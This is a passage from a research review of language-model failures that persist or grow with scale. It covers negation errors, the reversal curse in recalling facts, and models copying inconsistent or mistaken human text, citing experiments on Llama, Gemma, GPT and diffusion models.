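Work on model internals has also found that models often respond to negation without getting the answer right. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of two candidate answers. Across 162 questions, each in four templates, the models scored the right answer higher at least 91% of the time without the "not", but only 45–58% of the time with it. Adding "not" shifted the relative scores towards the right answer in 95–98% of cases, but often not far enough to put it ahead.

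To find out what was suppressing the right answer, the researchers disabled attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier words. From a chosen layer onwards, each position could draw only on itself and a neutral marker at the start of the text. With the best choice of layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. That layer was always in the second half of the network, and by then accuracy on positive prompts had almost reached its final level. On negated prompts, the later attention mostly promoted the associated answer. The researchers chose the best layer using the same questions they report scores for, which probably inflates the gain a little. About a third of the negated prompts still got wrong answers.

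The components that handle negation correctly come earlier. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first few layers attach information about "not" to the word it negates. Attention around layer 14 then passes on a representation of the whole phrase, which favours "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". Zhou and colleagues found replacement concepts like these in more than 80% of their examples, and direct suppression of the negated concept in more than 30%. Around layer 17, other attention components push the output back towards the original association. This is close to what we would expect from the distractor account, since the same network performs both the easy task and the real one, and the two push the answer in different directions.

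The researchers also tested copies of OLMo 2 saved during its training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. Neither size nor post-training can explain this pattern, because it appeared while a single model was learning to predict text. The recovery was again incomplete, and the finished model scored only 54%.

### Where negation still fails

Current models still make a version of BERT's mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that a model had answered correctly ("What is not the capital of Spain?") and checked whether the answer changed. Across eight models, the answer stayed the same in 37–71% of cases. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell with size, from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 53% at 12 billion and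 37% at 27 billion.

These are strange questions, though. Hardly anyone wants to know the name of a place that isn't the capital of Spain, so a reader might assume the "not" was a typo. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but some of the repeated answers could still be reasonable guesses at what the user meant. Overlooking a "not" would be harder to excuse in a moral prompt, where the mistake can turn a prohibition into permission.

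The form of the negation can matter a great deal. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) asked 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from statements containing words like "probably" and "might", with thinking turned off where possible. The models averaged 52.3% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Some of the strongest models dropped the most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%.

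Scores that far below chance suggest that the models were answering a different question. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Canberra is the capital?" invites a yes if Canberra is the capital. Hasan and colleagues raise this rhetorical reading, and it fits Sonnet's results. Sonnet answered yes 84.5% of the time in the "not" version and 23.5% of the time in the other. The large drops may therefore partly reflect that the models had learned ordinary usage better. The rhetorical reading can't fully explain the drops, because "Is it not probable that" can also be rhetorical, yet the models scored 57% on it and only 29% on "Does it not follow that".

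Word association is another reason prefixes might be easier. "Incorrect" has its own associations, while "not correct" still contains "correct". Zhang and colleagues found no clear inverse scaling on questions they negated with "un-" or "in-", or by changing "can" to "cannot". They suspected this was because these changes replace a word instead of adding one.

But negation within a word isn't easier on every test. On a reading-comprehension test that Tan and Blanco used, Llama 3.2 3B scored 56.4% when the negation was part of a word, as in "careless", and 60.5% when it was a separate word such as "not". The model also did worse on rarer negating expressions. Perhaps "incorrect" is easy because it is common enough to have strong associations of its own, unlike "uncarved".

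A model can also spot a negation without working out which part of the sentence it applies to. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave Qwen3-4B ten examples and asked it to identify the words that a "not" covered. It was right 76% of the time when it copied the words out, but only 33% when it had to give the last word alone. It scored zero when the answer had to be a string of ones and zeros, which probably reflects trouble with the format more than with negation.

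### Removed or covered over

By the standard set out earlier, scale has reduced negation errors without removing them. The studies of model internals suggest this is because models learn to override the association but don't lose it. If so, the override should fail most often where the association is strongest. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more likely it was to repeat that answer under negation.

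They also compared successes and failures inside Gemma 3 12B. One attention component normally directs more than a third of its attention to words like "Spain", which it uses to retrieve the answer. Under negation, this fell to 9% when the model changed its answer but only to 17% when it didn't. So negation also reduced this attention in the failures, but not enough. When the researchers doubled the effect of negation on a selected group of neurons, the model changed its answer in about 41% of the cases it had got wrong. These experiments used models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest models may work differently.

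Scale can strengthen the association as well as the override. Memo Trap is a clear case of word statistics producing wrong answers, and most model families got steadily worse on it with size. In results from 2023, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Scale therefore doesn't reliably remove failures caused by shallow word statistics, but it reduces them when the override grows faster than the association.

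Post-training can also hide a failure without fixing it. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on examples of acceptable answers to negated questions. On new questions of the same kind, the model changed its answer 97% of the time when the question was negated, but nearly always to one of the same few substitutes. When the original answer was the model's most common substitute, it changed its answer 19% of the time, down from 34% before the training. The model had learned a new shortcut instead of learning to exclude the original answer.

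Their own training method worked better. It requires a larger correction when the model is more confident in its original answer, and it doesn't specify what the replacement should be. After training on one benchmark, the model changed its answer 85% of the time on five others, up from 47%, and its answers stayed varied. But it succeeded only 40% of the time when the original answer was the most common substitute.

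### What the training text predicts

The training-signal explanation also predicts that negation errors will decline. Ordinary text contains many negated sentences, and a model that ignores "not" will predict some of their words badly, which raises its loss. If negated sentences are only a small share of the text, though, models should learn negation late, as they should rare wordings of a fact.

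Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 models of several sizes. They added a sentence to film reviews stating that the review "does suggest" or "does not suggest" that the film is good or bad. They fine-tuned the models on this text, varying the share of examples with a negation. After one pass through the data with a 0.01% share, accuracy on negated sentences fell as model size increased. At 0.1% the trend was U-shaped, and at 1% accuracy rose steadily with size. Making three passes instead of one had much the same effect as adding negated examples.

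This experiment is close to the one still missing for two-step questions, because the researchers set the amount of exposure beforehand and trained models of several sizes. The result favours the training-signal explanation, since the surface-versus-storage explanation doesn't account for three different curves from the same set of models. But GPT-2 models are small, and a single sentence pattern is much easier to learn than negation in general.

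Extra training on real text supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Tan and Blanco trained small models to predict whether the next sentence in a Wikipedia article would contain a negation. The best version of this training raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on NeQA from 63% to 73%, slightly above Text davinci v3's 71%. However, continued training on text without negation also raised the score, to 67%, so some of the gain may have had little to do with negation. Training on text without negation lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 38% to 31%.

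Training on plenty of negated text does not always prevent negation errors, either. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on invented facts, with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It recalled about 90% of the sentences it had seen but got only about 20% of new ones right, although the new ones followed from patterns in the training text. After they fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it scored 100%. So the model could learn negation, but predicting missing words had not taught it to apply what it had learned to new sentences. Hasan and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Thinh Truong and colleagues in which larger models handled negation either no better than smaller ones or worse, and only instruction tuning helped.

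The two explanations lead to different predictions about questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?". Such questions are presumably very rare in training text, so under the training-signal explanation, models of any size should keep getting them wrong unless post-training covers them or learning carries over from more ordinary negation. Under the surface-versus-storage explanation, the errors should keep becoming less common as models grow. The fall from 61% to 37% in Gemma 3 seems to favor the surface-versus-storage explanation, but all three of those models had been through post-training. Testing base models of several sizes would separate the effect of size from that of post-training, provided that researchers first counted how often such questions appear in the training text.

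## One-way storage of facts and the reversal curse

The surface-versus-storage explanation also predicts which failures scale will not fix. If the training text always mentions one thing before another, a model should learn to recall the second from the first but not the reverse. Extra parameters should only let it store more of these one-way facts. The reversal curse is the main evidence for this half of the explanation.

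### Why one order does not teach the other

Let A be a person's name and B a description that fits nobody else, and treat each as a single token. The sentence "A is B" then adds

−log p(A) − log p(is | A) − log p(B | A is)

to the loss. The last term rewards the model for giving the description after the name. Answering "Who is B?" depends on p(A | B is), the probability of the name after the description, and no term in the sum contains it. The name does have its own term, but the model predicts the name from whatever came before the sentence, so this term teaches it little more than how common the name is.

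Bayes' rule seems to offer a way back, because

p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / p(B).

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common names, and the model gives the description B a probability of 0.9 after the right name and 0.0001 after each of the others. The right name contributes 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 to p(B), and the other 999 together contribute about 0.0001. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the right name given B is then about 0.9. Anyone who kept one consistent table of names and descriptions could therefore get from the description to the name without learning that direction separately.

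A language model keeps no such table. When it reads "B is", it computes the next token directly from B, without checking how well each name predicts B. It does define a joint distribution, but over strings of text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the probability of a string can be split into predictions from left to right or from right to left. Bayes' rule can therefore give the probability that a sentence ending in "is B" began with A. But the reverse question starts a new sentence with B, and the laws of probability don't link the two sentences' probabilities.

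Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer with fixed attention. Under their assumptions, training on forward facts alone leads to weights that give every candidate name, including the correct one, the same score on a reverse question.

Researchers can still get better answers from a model by applying Bayes' rule to its probabilities themselves. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, had four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters pick a person's child from a list of 64 names. One method scored each name as a continuation of "[parent]'s child is", correcting for the name's baseline probability. The other put each name into "[child]'s parent is" and scored the parent's name as the continuation. If both probabilities came from one joint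 distribution, the two methods would rank the names identically. But the first method picked a true child for 73% of parents and the second for 88%. With similar-looking names in the lists, the figures were 56% and 71%.

Even 73% is far above the 2% or so expected from guessing, so these models had some knowledge of the reverse direction. Shared surnames help, and real text often mentions a family in both orders. Researchers have to invent a fact to be sure that a model has seen it in only one order.

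### Invented celebrities and real ones

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on facts about made-up celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington", the director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty of the facts always put the name first and 30 always put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each fact in the same order. For the description-first facts, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. For the name-first facts, it produced the right description 50.0% of the time when prompted with the name, and the right name 0.0% of the time when prompted with the description. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because an exact match is harder to achieve for a long description than for a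 name.

Accuracy might miss a weak trace of the reverse fact, so the researchers also compared the probabilities the models gave to the correct name and a random one. They tested 12 fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and found no significant difference in any of them. By the standard set earlier, this failure clearly persisted with scale.

Several attempts to help the models reverse facts learned in training made no difference. The researchers added facts about other celebrities in both orders, to show the models that such facts can be reversed, and tried a larger dataset of 40,000 documents and another model family. Yet GPT-3 models of every size reversed a fact almost perfectly when the prompt contained it, along with three worked examples.

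These experiments used models fine-tuned on a small number of facts, but models learn most facts during pretraining. Berglund and colleagues cite a 2023 study of pretraining by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training passages affect a model's answers. In models of up to 52 billion parameters, passages that mentioned A before B had far more influence on whether the model produced B when given A than passages that mentioned B first.

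The best-known figures from the 2023 work come from a test in which Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for a child, it succeeded 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when asked about her.

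The two percentages cover different sets of pairs. The 33% includes only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its forward score on them is 100% by definition. A reverse question also counted as correct if any of ten attempts was right. GPT-4 may have learned in post-training to avoid identifying private individuals, but the Llama 1 base models, which had no post-training, were also much better at naming parents than children. Since nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text, Berglund and colleagues treated this result as tentative.

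### Facts that models store but cannot recall

Newer models do much better on real facts. Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of Wikipedia facts, to tell whether a model answers wrongly because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but can't recall it when asked.

The researchers tested storage, which they call encoding, by giving a model the original Wikipedia passage up to just before the answer. The model either continued the text or answered a question placed at the end of it. With thinking turned off, a fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were correct. They tested recall by asking about the fact without the passage, in both directions. A direct question asks for whatever the article mentions second, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. A reverse question gives the club and asks for the band.

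GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not reliably recall a quarter to a third of them. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

Reverse questions lost this disadvantage in multiple choice. Nine models found them easier than the direct ones, and the other four showed little difference. Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.

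Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one of them. The encoding test can't establish this because it only tests the forward direction. The passage mentions Oasis and the model supplies the club, so a model that stored the association only in that direction would pass.

Multiple choice is weaker evidence than it looks, too. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and asked them to match a description to a name:

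| Order in training | Free answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

Guessing among four options would give 25%. In the second row, the models could produce the name unaided but could not pick it out of a list.

Lin and colleagues propose that models start from the names in the prompt. When they asked four of the models to state a relevant fact before choosing, that fact usually had a name as its subject. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" can look up each name in the options and check which description fits. If the model was trained with the description first, it cannot look anything up from a name, so the options only distract it.

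WikiProfile allows the same shortcut. When a reverse question offers four bands as options, the model can recall in the forward direction where each band first played. The multiple-choice results therefore fit one-way storage at least as well as two-way association. Seo and Lim's second scoring method applies the same shortcut from outside the model.

Thinking could work similarly, with the model writing down candidates and checking each one forwards. Calderon and colleagues argue instead that thinking makes stored facts easier to recall, because it recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they had not encoded. But checking candidates would produce the same pattern, since a model can only check a fact forwards if it has stored it. If thinking works this way, it should help less when the right candidate is hard to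 think of. A two-step question always has a first step the model can look up forwards, whereas a reverse question may have none.

It would be tempting to read the fall from a 46-point gap in GPT-4 to a 9-point gap in GPT-5 as an effect of scale. But the tests differ too much for that:

- The 2023 test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction. WikiProfile chose its facts independently of any model's answers and then used the separate completion test to decide which ones a model had encoded.
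- One correct answer in ten was enough in 2023, whereas WikiProfile required more than half.
- Celebrities' parents are often obscure, and some have several children. Calderon and colleagues discarded any fact for which a web search turned up more than one answer in either direction.
- GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4 in its training data and post-training.

The result for invented facts, 96.7% against 0.1%, is even further from the WikiProfile figures. Berglund and colleagues made sure their models never saw those facts in reverse, while a fact from Wikipedia may appear elsewhere on the web in either order. GPT-5's 74% could mean that it reverses facts well, or that it has read most of them in both orders.

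In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that the model had not encoded from 85% to 23%. But the share it had encoded and could not recall grew with size, peaking at 40% of all facts when the models answered without thinking. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that scale improves storage more than recall. Some of the growth, though, is because larger models had encoded more facts that they could then fail to recall, while the 1-billion-parameter model had encoded only 15%. The recall failures also include failures on direct questions, so they don't measure the reversal curse alone.

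### Training the model to predict the source

If the curse comes from a missing term in the loss, adding that term should remove it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with two methods that hide words during training. The first shows the model a copy of a sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the full sentence, and scores its predictions of the full version. When the blanks hide the source (A), the model has to work it out from the target (B). The second is the method used to train BERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides.

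The models saw many facts in both orders and the test facts only forwards. Ordinary next-token training left accuracy on the reversed test facts near zero. The other columns give accuracy for the two methods, and then for versions of them that never hid the source:

| Test | BERT-style training | Blanked copy, then full text | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
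| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, a model trained on the blanked copies still had to predict the source's name as part of the full sentence. But the name was visible in the copy, so the model could repeat it without learning anything about how to get from B to A. The term that matters is therefore the one for A given B, as the derivation suggests. (The two methods used different models on the last two tests, a 340-million-parameter BERT and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so the differences between them may not come from the methods.)

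On the abstract symbols, BERT-style training did not work reliably when it hid only the source, even though this trained the model to predict the source. It succeeded consistently only when it sometimes hid the source and sometimes the target.

The researchers then compared each cured model's internal state just before it answered a forward question with its state just before it answered the reverse. If both answers came from one stored fact, the two states should be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts. They were far apart under both methods. A simple classifier also found nothing distinctive about the step from a fact to its reverse, which resembled the step to an unrelated fact in Gemma and the step to another fact about the same source in the BERT-style models. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that training had added a second, separate entry for the reverse direction.

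This part of the evidence is only suggestive. The model's state just before it answers presumably reflects the answer, and a fact and its reverse have different answers, so some distance is likely even if the model looks both up in the same place. The distance comparison averaged over just 20 facts, and the researchers note that their classifier could have missed a more complicated link.

Golovneva and colleagues supplied the missing term more crudely, by training on a second copy of the text in reverse order. If this copy keeps multi-word names intact, "Cruise was born … to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes a string that starts with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "Cruise". On a symbolic task, reversing text this way raised reverse accuracy from 0% to 100%. When the words inside names were also reversed, accuracy was much lower on long names, falling to 2% for five-word names.

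Their test on 100,000 invented biographies shows how closely the training text has to match the question. Each biography gave a person's name and then six details. After ordinary training, models never recovered the full name from the details, but models trained with the reversed copies did so 99% of the time. Given only three of the details, these models were right 88% of the time, and given only the birth date, they were never right. In the reversed text the name comes after most or all of the details, so the models had learned to predict it from the details together and not from the date alone.

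The gains on real people were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to name the celebrity child of a given parent. Reverse training raised the share answered correctly within ten attempts from 4% to 10%. But these models recalled few of the facts in either direction. In the easier direction, from celebrity to parent, none got more than 5% right within ten attempts.

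### Remedies that never show the reversed fact

Ma and colleagues use a method called the identity bridge, which is harder to reconcile with a strict training-signal explanation. Its basic form adds statements with no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". In their one-layer model, these statements change the weights that training produces. The model has to connect each name to itself as well as A to B, and the simplest weights that do both also connect B to A. Ma and colleagues proved that the right name then scores higher than any other on a reverse question.

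The basic form failed on a real model, Llama 3.2 1B, but a rewritten version worked. For a fictional couple, the model learned that "the name of Alice's husband" is Bob, that "the wife of Alice's husband" is Alice, and that "the name of Bob" is Bob. Although no training sentence went from Bob's name to Alice's, the model then correctly named the husband's wife for about half of 100 such couples, compared with none after training on the forward facts alone.

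The loss had no term for "Alice" after "the wife of Bob", so the strict explanation implies that the model should have failed. But the second statement comes close to supplying one, because it trains the model to predict "Alice" after "the wife of Alice's husband". If the model represents "Alice's husband" internally as something like Bob, this also trains a step from Bob to Alice. Ma and colleagues show something related: in their one-layer model, the task is equivalent to transferring what the model learned about "Alice's husband" to "Bob".

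The remedy is also fragile. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but 10% when they were three tokens long. Models learned a shortcut of copying the final name in the question, so when asked who Bob's wife is, they answer "Bob". When Seo and Lim tried an identity bridge with an 8-billion-parameter model on real parents and children, the model gave a correct full name for only 1.3% of the reverse questions.

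Masked diffusion models offer better evidence about storage. They are trained to generate text by filling in blanks anywhere in a passage, and they can use the words on both sides. Researchers usually credit this training objective for their milder reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the objective can't be the whole reason. When training hides A in "A is B", the model learns to produce A from a B to the right of the blank. The question "B is …?" puts B on the left, and the objective alone doesn't explain why learning one arrangement should help with the other.

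Their answer is that the two arrangements share storage. In a one-layer model, the contribution of B to the score for A is

α × Y,

where Y measures how strongly B points to A, and α is the attention that the blank pays to B. With the usual ways of encoding word positions, α depends on where B stands but Y does not. Training on "A is B" with A hidden increases Y, and the reverse question can then use the same Y, provided that the model still pays attention to B from the other side.

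Jeon and colleagues tested this on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. On sequences of ten symbols, a one-layer diffusion model got 43% of reverse questions right and a left-to-right model got none, although both scored over 99% in the forward direction. The researchers then changed only how the diffusion model encoded positions. Its reverse accuracy was 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the stored content and 99.8% with one that only adjusts attention by distance.

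This is consistent with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues inferred. Although the two word orders share an entry, each direction of the fact has its own. The value Y stores the step from B to A, and a different value stores the step from A to B.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) reaches a similar view from experiments on larger models. A left-to-right model processes the subject of a sentence without access to the words after it, so it looks facts up from the subject. A diffusion model can look a fact up from whichever of the fact's two entities is visible, but what it looks up still depends on the direction of the question. Existing methods for editing a single fact in a diffusion model edit only the forward direction and leave reverse answers unchanged. Guo and colleagues edited both directions, which raised accuracy on reverse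 questions from 22% to 63% in one model and from 20% to 84% in another.

Training a model to fill in blanks doesn't always remove the reversal curse, either. Seo and Lim converted an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model into a diffusion model and trained it on real child-to-parent facts with words hidden at random. It gave a correct full name for less than 2% of the reverse questions. When they trained models of this kind on the true parent-to-child answers, the models reproduced 92% of them.

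### Rival or result

The training-signal and surface-versus-storage explanations both predict that adding parameters won't help a model reverse a fact it has seen in only one order. The flat results from 350 million to 175 billion parameters therefore support both. The masking experiments favour the training-signal explanation, because reversal never worked without a signal for predicting the source. So one-way storage does not look like an independent cause. An ordinary language model stores facts in one direction largely because its training rewards only that direction.

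But a missing signal doesn't explain the failure by itself. Models learn many things that no term in the loss directly rewards, such as how to answer most rewordings of a fact. Explaining why this learning doesn't carry over to the reverse direction also requires an account of how models store facts.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two copies of a small model the same invented capitals, written only as plain statements ("The capital of X is Y"). One copy had already seen other capitals in five formats, while the other had seen them only as statements. When both were asked for the new capitals in a list format that neither had seen, the first copy got 97.7% right and the second got none. Earlier practice on currencies worked nearly as well as practice on capitals. Models can therefore learn how to retrieve facts by practicing on one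 set, then apply that to another.

The same kind of practice does not teach left-to-right models to reverse facts. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' symbolic test, the training text gave almost 20,000 facts in both directions and 200 in only one. After next-token training, accuracy at reversing those 200 was still near zero. The results probably differ because all of Jang and colleagues' formats mention the country before the capital. A model can answer in a new format from an entry it already has, but a reverse question needs an entry that training never created.

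The design of the network also matters. Jeon and colleagues trained diffusion models on the same text with the same objective, but reverse accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 99.8% depending on how the models encoded positions. Differences in training signal cannot explain that range. As with two-step questions, a missing signal reduces accuracy mainly because of how the network stores what it learns.

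Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that the curse arises because a model represents the same concept inconsistently, for example when it reads a name as a subject and when it predicts the name as an object, and because it entangles different concepts. They built models that overcame the curse by addressing these two faults, but the designs relied on the position of the concepts in each sentence being known in advance. If they are right, a better architecture could reverse facts without any signal for the reverse direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested standard networks, so their results don't rule this out.

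In the networks in common use, one-way storage is best understood as the way a missing signal causes the failure. This changes the prediction that the curse should persist at any scale. If storage follows the signal, the curse should persist as parameters increase but fade as the training text grows, because a larger text states more facts in both orders. It should fade first for well-known facts and last for obscure ones, which many texts mention only once.

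Some evidence suggests that models recall a fact better in the order that appears more often in their training text. In most of Seo and Lim's facts, the child was the famous one, and the models did better with sentences that started from the child. The researchers then collected 1,024 facts in which only the parent was famous, and the models did better with sentences that started from the parent. They suggest that text about a famous person usually makes that person the subject of the sentence, so models are trained more on that order. But the two sets of people also differ in era and in their names, which could have affected the results. A clean test would need counts of how often each order appears in the training text.

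## Imitation of inconsistent human text

People rarely make the mistake behind the reversal curse, so copying human text probably doesn't cause it. Other inconsistencies are common in people. For example, many would accept a medical treatment with a "90% survival rate" but hesitate over one with a "10% mortality rate", which psychologists call the framing effect. According to the imitation explanation, language models show this effect because they learned to predict text written by people who show it.

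### Why a better predictor might be less consistent

Suppose that in the training text, 80% of patients accept the treatment after the survival wording and 50% accept it after the mortality wording. A model's average loss on these answers is

H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q),

where P stands for the frequencies in the text and Q for the model's probabilities. The first part, the entropy, measures how unpredictable people's answers are, and no model can reduce it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies, as in the earlier Canberra example. Here that means 0.8 after the first wording and 0.5 after the second. A model that gives 0.65 both times is perfectly consistent, but if the two wordings are equally common, its loss is about 0.05 higher per answer. Training therefore rewards the model for learning the inconsistency. If small models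 miss the difference between the wordings and large ones pick it up, scale will make the contradiction worse.

A model that imitates human text can be inconsistent even if every writer is consistent. People who call a tax on inheritances a "death tax" tend to oppose it, while people who call it an "estate tax" are more likely to support it. Each person may hold a steady view, but a model that predicts all of them will express different opinions of the same tax depending on its name.

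Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, make a similar argument about cognitive biases in general, meaning systematic departures from sound reasoning. They argue that these biases are present throughout the statistics of language, so a model that learns which words people use together also learns the biases.

If a model is inconsistent because it imitates human text, its bias should match the human bias in direction and roughly in size. Base models should already have the bias, larger ones should have it at least as strongly as smaller ones, and only later training should remove it.

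Many tests record only a model's most likely answer, which can distort comparisons between the size of its bias and that of people. Suppose people accept the treatment 60% of the time after one wording and 40% after the other. A model that imitated them perfectly but always gave its most likely answer would always accept after the first wording and always refuse after the second, although the human difference is only 20 points. If the human figures were 80% and 60%, the model would accept after both wordings and show no bias. Sampling the model's answers or using its probabilities allows a fairer comparison.

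### TruthfulQA, then and now

The first strong evidence that scale could make models copy human errors more came from a test of falsehoods rather than contradictions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that you can't see anything in it, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

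The largest GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, did best of any model, answering 58% of questions truthfully. A human participant scored 94%. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. In the GPT-Neo/J family, for example, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

Two features of the test made large models look worse. It counted "No comment" as truthful, which helped small models because they gave fewer informative answers. And when writing about half of the questions, Lin and colleagues discarded candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. But the decline with size also appeared in other model families, and in a multiple-choice version where a model could not score with an uninformative answer. Larger models did better than smaller ones on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception,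 so the wording was probably not the problem, and imitation was a good explanation for the models of 2021.

It fits later models less well. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, report that the most capable models now often get the highest scores, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Post-training accounts for part of the change, since base models scored well below chat models that did equally well on general benchmarks. But scores had also stopped falling with size in base models, and seemed to be rising. This is a problem for the imitation explanation, because base models get no separate training in truthfulness. (Evans and colleagues were unsure whether the same is true when base models write their own answers without examples.)

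One possible reason is that larger models are better at working out which kind of writer to predict. The standard TruthfulQA prompt begins with ordinary trivia questions and answers, and a good predictor might infer that whoever answered those would not believe that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The model would still be imitating people, but more reliable ones. If so, the imitation explanation is harder to test, because it predicts that larger models will keep making common mistakes only in contexts where people would make them.

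Newer models may also score better on TruthfulQA because they were trained on its answers. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the benchmark has leaked into training data. A base model trained on the benchmark could improve its score without becoming less likely to repeat misconceptions.

The multiple-choice scores have other problems. TurnTrout showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that a simple decision tree could pick the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models did better on it than on the old version, which suggests that they had not been relying on the flaw. But *Judging by the cover* describes a classifier that picks the true answer in the new version 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing,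 using only six features of an answer's style and never seeing the question. A high score on TruthfulQA is therefore no longer good evidence that a model has stopped copying misconceptions.

In the earlier Qwen3 results, larger models contradicted themselves less often when these same questions were reworded. The imitation explanation predicts the opposite if people's wording and beliefs vary together.

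### Mistakes that people make

McKenzie and colleagues attribute larger models' worse performance to imitation in only one Inverse Scaling Prize task, Modus Tollens. In this task, the model must decide whether "not P" follows from "if P then Q" and "not Q". The inference is valid, but psychologists have known since the 1960s that people often get this kind of inference wrong. In every model family tested during the contest, small models scored near 100% and large ones near 0%.

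These scores are more extreme than copying human mistakes would produce. The organisers' human checkers agreed with the official answers 98.8% of the time. The checkers were probably more careful than most writers, but a model that copied them would nearly always be right. The correct answer to every question was "yes", so a small model could score 100% by always saying yes, and a larger one could score 0% by always saying no. A change in which word the model prefers would produce the same curve without any copied reasoning.

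Later results don't fit well either. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the task both before and after some fine-tuning. The two largest PaLM models did better than the next smaller one, although the largest still did worse than the smallest.

The organisers found a better example in a 2021 test of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs, and the gap between buggy and clean prompts grew with model size, even though larger models wrote more correct code overall. Imitation explains this well, because buggy code is likely to be followed by more bugs, and a model that predicts text better should therefore add more bugs after a buggy prompt. The larger models could evidently write better code than they did after such prompts.

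McKenzie and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which larger models showed more social bias when the context was ambiguous. One of the study's datasets, BBQ, includes questions about which of two people did something when the text doesn't say. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three post-trained models on ambiguous questions from BBQ, and 83–91% of the time the models correctly answered that it was impossible to tell. We would expect both results if scale had strengthened a copied bias and later training had suppressed it. However, the two studies used different models, and confirming this explanation would require comparing each model before and after post-training.

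### Swapping the instruction data

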